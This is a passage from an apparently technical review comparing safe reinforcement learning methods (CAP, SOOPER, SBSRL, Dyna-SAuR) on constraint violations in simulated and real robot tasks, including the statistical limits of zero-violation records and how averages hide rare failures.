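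| Penalty scale κ | Half-cheetah, violations in 100 episodes | Half-cheetah, return | Car-Racing, violations in 200 episodes | Car-Racing, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 80.0 | 1,588 | 184.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 1,774 | 149.0 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1,093 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −37 | 52.0 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted (CAP) | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93.3 | 21.7 |

CAP almost eliminated violations on half-cheetah. On Car-Racing it only halved them, and nearly every second episode still violated the constraint. A budget of zero is hard to meet when the agent has to learn what makes the wheels skid, and a car driven at random skids in about 159 steps per episode. The late violations were mild, with CAP averaging 0.4 skidding steps per episode over the last ten episodes, compared with 9.3 without the penalty.

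Fixing κ at 1 kept the half-cheetah within budget in every episode but gave three quarters of CAP's return. The adjustment rule therefore increased reward but allowed a few violations, as expected, because it lowers κ whenever the cost is below budget. On Car-Racing, κ = 10 led to more violations than κ = 1, possibly because a very large penalty makes every step count as unsafe, so all plans tie and the planner can't rank a clean turn above a skid.

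### Agents that had not learned to run

Ma and colleagues also trained three agents that had neither a model nor an ensemble: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which ignores cost; PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier on cost; and FOCOPS, another method for constrained problems. After 100 episodes on half-cheetah, none of the three had any violations, which looks better than CAP's 1.7.

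PPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no violations because they could not yet run fast enough to break the speed limit. A robot that moves at random has a cost of 53, far below the budget of 152. After 100 episodes, PPO's cost was still 98, and its return was less than half of CAP's. PPO-Lagrangian had identical results to PPO at this point, as one would expect if its multiplier was still zero because the cost had never reached the budget.

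The violations occurred after the robots had learned to run. PPO-Lagrangian's return after 1,000 episodes was about the same as CAP's after 100 (1,437 against 1,456), but it had exceeded the budget in 108 of those 1,000 episodes. FOCOPS had exceeded it in 203 and PPO in 378. CAP was much safer when the methods are compared at equal return, which is fairer than comparing them after equal training time.

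An agent can also avoid violations by giving up the task. On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 101 of its first 200 episodes and in none of the next 800, because it had learned to keep the car still. Its return was −3.2, compared with 3.9 for random driving.

### SOOPER and SBSRL

CAP's half-cheetah experiment started from 1,000 random steps. SOOPER and SBSRL start from a policy or a dataset that already contains much of the information the agent needs to stay safe, so their recorded violations can't be compared directly with CAP's.

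Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks involving a pole on a cart, a walker, a humanoid, a small robot among hazards, and a race car. The reserve policies came from simulators with different physics. The race car's simulator, for example, left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They ran each task five times. During training, they repeatedly estimated the expected cost from 128 episodes, and they report the highest of these estimates, which is a suitably strict choice.

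SOOPER satisfied the constraint on all five tasks. The comparison methods started from the same policies and also learned a model. They included two standard solvers for constrained problems and SAILR, which switches to a backup policy. Where a comparison method also satisfied the constraint, SOOPER obtained similar or higher reward.

SOOPER also met the constraint when it controlled the cart from three small greyscale images, and on a navigation task where its reserve policy came from recorded data. On the real race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the reward roughly doubled over five runs while the cost stayed within budget.

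Vignola and colleagues tested the deep version of SBSRL, with an ensemble of five models, on a similar set of five simulated tasks. They trained five starting models on the same recorded data and continued each in five separate runs, for 25 runs per task. None of these runs exceeded the budget in any training episode. However, this count excludes any violations that occurred while the recorded data was being collected, and the policy that collected it may have been unsafe.

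A version of SBSRL that applies the constraint only to the average of the ensemble members' cost estimates earned about the same reward as the full version, but only the full version met the constraint consistently in all runs. MBPO, the general model-based method on which both SBSRL and SOOPER build, uses an ensemble but adds no caution for model error. It violated the constraint on some tasks.

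On the real race car, the budget was 15 units of kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch the tyres lightly and still be within budget. SBSRL stayed within this budget over 75 episodes in each of three runs and earned more reward than its starting policy. The version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training.

The same study compared SBSRL with ActSafe, but only in tests with Gaussian processes. These tests used a pendulum with a budget on angular speed and a cart with a budget on its distance from the centre, with five runs per task. SBSRL stayed within budget on both, and on the pendulum it found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which ignored reward for its first three or five episodes. These runs support testing a plan under many sampled models, but they don't show whether five neural networks are an adequate sample.

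### A filter that counts every failure

Dyna-SAuR has no budget for constraint violations, so entering a forbidden state even once counts as a failure. Eisele and colleagues tested it on two simulated systems. A cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without running off or letting its pole tilt more than 24 degrees. A two-legged walker had to keep its height and tilt within limits. If the walker jumps too hard, nothing it does in the air can prevent a failure, so the filter has to act before take-off.

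In ten runs per task with a seven-member ensemble, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run on the cart, where each round of training adds 40,000 steps, or at least 80 episodes. On both the cart and the walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods: PPO-Lagrangian, which uses no ensemble; a method that learns a similar filter by trial and error in the environment; and a method that uses the same kind of ensemble but has no safety mechanism. Among the safe methods, Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward on the cart and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker.

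Violations were counted only after the initial data collection, which took 4 million steps for the walker. The other methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison between methods is fair. But episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the walker's initial collection included at least 8,000 of them. This collection was unconstrained, and a random action replaced every second action the controller chose. On a real walker, the falls in those episodes would have done as much damage as any later ones.

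### What a record without violations rules out

A few runs can't show that violations are rare. After n independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The calculation is the same as for ensemble members that all predict safety.

| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate per run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | SBSRL on the real race car |
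| 5 | 45% | SOOPER on each simulated task |
| 25 | 11% | SBSRL on each simulated task |
| 100 | 3% | CAP on the grids |

Even the figure of 11% is too low, because the 25 runs were not independent. Each of the five starting models was used for five runs. If a poor starting model would have made all five of its runs fail, the test amounts to five independent trials, and the highest plausible violation rate is 45%. All five starting models also came from one dataset, so the test is only a single trial of how often a new dataset would lead to a violation, and it can't exclude any rate below 95%.

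One could instead count the 225 episodes in the three 75-episode runs on the race car. If the episodes were independent, the highest plausible violation rate would be 1.3% per episode. This is the same result as 63% per run, because at 1.3% per episode, a run of 75 episodes has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

Pooling runs from different tasks doesn't help much either. SOOPER's five tasks with five runs each also make 25 runs, but the 11% limit then applies to the average rate across those tasks, and the rate on one of them could be far higher.

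Violations may still be unlikely despite these limits. If the agent stayed well below its budget in every run, there is good reason to expect a low rate. But supporting the claim that fewer than 1% of runs would contain a violation requires either 299 independent runs without one or an argument that doesn't depend on counting violations.

### What an average can hide

Many results, including most of those for the race car, are averages over episodes or runs. Averages suit a constraint on expected cost, and with 128 episodes per policy, Wendl and colleagues can estimate that cost fairly well in simulation.

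The same average is a poor measure of rare accidents. If one of the 128 episodes ended in a crash with a cost of 1,000 and the others had zero cost, the average would be 7.8, which is within a budget of 10. Even if none of the 128 episodes had a crash, the probability of one could still be as high as 2.3% per episode.

On a real robot, each policy usually runs only once before the agent updates it, so researchers cannot measure its expected cost directly. Both race car studies therefore report the mean cost over runs at each episode, with its standard error. This can hide violations in individual runs. If three runs had costs of 5, 5 and 20, the mean would be 10 and the standard error 5, so the error band would stay within the budget of 15 even though one run exceeded it.

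In the grid experiments, the average cost was misleading. Without a penalty it was 0.0965, slightly lower than CAP's 0.098, and both were below the budget of 0.1. Yet a third of the policies without a penalty exceeded the budget, compared with none of CAP's. Costs varied more from grid to grid without the penalty, and low costs on some grids offset high costs on others in the average.

Another case comes from the Gaussian process tests of SBSRL, where Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of sampling models. With one of them, the cart slightly exceeded its budget. They report a violation of 0.0057, averaged over five training runs with five evaluation episodes each. The standard deviation is so large relative to this average that only one of the five runs can have contained any violation. In that run, the worst episode exceeded the budget by about 0.127, or 22 times the reported average.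 This is still a small violation, but averaging would shrink a serious one in the same way.

### How much of the safety comes from the spread

The comparison between SBSRL and its average-only version best isolates what the ensemble's disagreement contributes. Both versions have the same networks, data and starting point, and differ only in whether the constraint applies to every ensemble member or to the average. The average-only version did worse, so the starting data and the ensemble's predictions were not enough by themselves, and requiring safety under every member helped.

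CAP's experiments separate the causes less clearly. On Car-Racing, penalizing the members' disagreement cut violations from 184 to 93. On half-cheetah, the penalty is the learned noise, which has little to do with lack of data, yet violations fell from 80 to fewer than 2. The tasks are too different for this to show that learned noise is the better measure, but the half-cheetah result shows that a penalty can prevent most violations without using the members' disagreement. Running slowly is safe on this task, and almost any penalty that makes the robot more cautious will slow it down.

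The same doubt applies to SBSRL. Using the worst of five estimates may have been safer than using the average only because the worst estimate was higher. A control experiment could test this by giving the average-only version a tighter budget, such as 10 instead of 15 on the race car. If that version then stayed below 15 and earned as much reward as SBSRL, the disagreement among ensemble members would have added no benefit over a fixed margin. None of the four studies reports such a control.

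Two results suggest that disagreement does more than add caution. In simulation, SBSRL earned about as much reward as its average-only version, whereas a fixed margin large enough to prevent violations would probably have reduced reward somewhat in states where the model was already accurate. In the simulated car test by Seo and colleagues, disagreement was a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar hazard than learned noise was. Disagreement therefore seems to matter most when the danger lies outside the data, while a fixed margin may do nearly as well for dangers within it, such as exceeding a speed limit.

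For SOOPER, the reserve policy probably contributes as much to safety as the ensemble's spread does. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method whose reserve policy was a hand-written rule that brakes the robot. That method also met the constraint but learned more slowly. In another test, they kept SOOPER's switching rule but trained the policy with CRPO, a standard solver. The agent again learned safely, so the safety came mainly from the switching rule rather than the training method.

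The switch depends on both the reserve policy and the penalty for disagreement. Only the test of penalty weights on the cart varied the penalty separately, and there, larger weights made the agent meet its constraint more consistently. Wendl and colleagues credit the reserve policy for SOOPER's tolerance of random disturbances, and they expect this tolerance to last as long as the policy is conservative enough.

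Training also affects constraint costs. When SOOPER's simulated runs continued past the point where the reserve policy would take over, these costs remained high on both the cart and the simulated race car, although the ensemble and the switching rule were unchanged.

The Dyna-SAuR experiments similarly show that a good measure of uncertainty is not enough if the filter can't learn to act on it. Eisele and colleagues removed parts of the filter's design one at a time while keeping the ensemble and its uncertainty threshold. With a less compact representation of the forbidden actions, the filter failed to learn a reliable rule, and on the walker this version had the most failures and the lowest reward of all those tested. Failures also rose when training no longer emphasized states from which earlier simulated runs had failed. They did not test a version without the threshold, so their results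 can't show how many failures it prevented.

### Calibration and violations in the same runs

None of these four studies measures, for an ensemble, both how often the error bounds hold and how often the agent breaks its constraint. Vignola and colleagues describe their starting model as empirically calibrated but give no coverage figures. Singh measured coverage in detail but trained no policy.

Eisele and colleagues checked prediction errors for models from a Dyna-SAuR training run. Every error they tested in the region labeled "certain" was small, yet some runs on the cart may still have had a failure. Small one-step errors may have added up, the filter may be imperfect, or the model may have had larger errors outside the two slices of the state space they tested. Matching each failure to the model's prediction just before it would show which was responsible.

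Without such measurements, a good safety record could mean either that the agent's cost bounds are correct or that they are wrong but unused budget prevented violations. Suppose an agent with a budget of 15 predicts a pessimistic cost of 8 for a policy whose true expected cost is 12. The bound is wrong, but the policy still meets the constraint. If the agent later finds a more rewarding policy with a pessimistic cost of 14 and the same error of 4, the true cost will be 18, which is over budget. Until then, the agent's record would be the same as that of an agent whose bounds are correct.

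The agent already calculates a pessimistic bound on each policy's expected cost before running it. In simulation, 128 episodes give a good estimate of the true expected cost, so comparing the two after every update would show how often the bound fails, including when the failure does no harm. On a real car with one episode per policy, the comparison is noisier because the cost of a single unlucky episode can exceed a correct bound on the expected cost. The three SBSRL runs would still have provided 225 pairs of predicted and measured costs, enough to show whether the bound was regularly too low.
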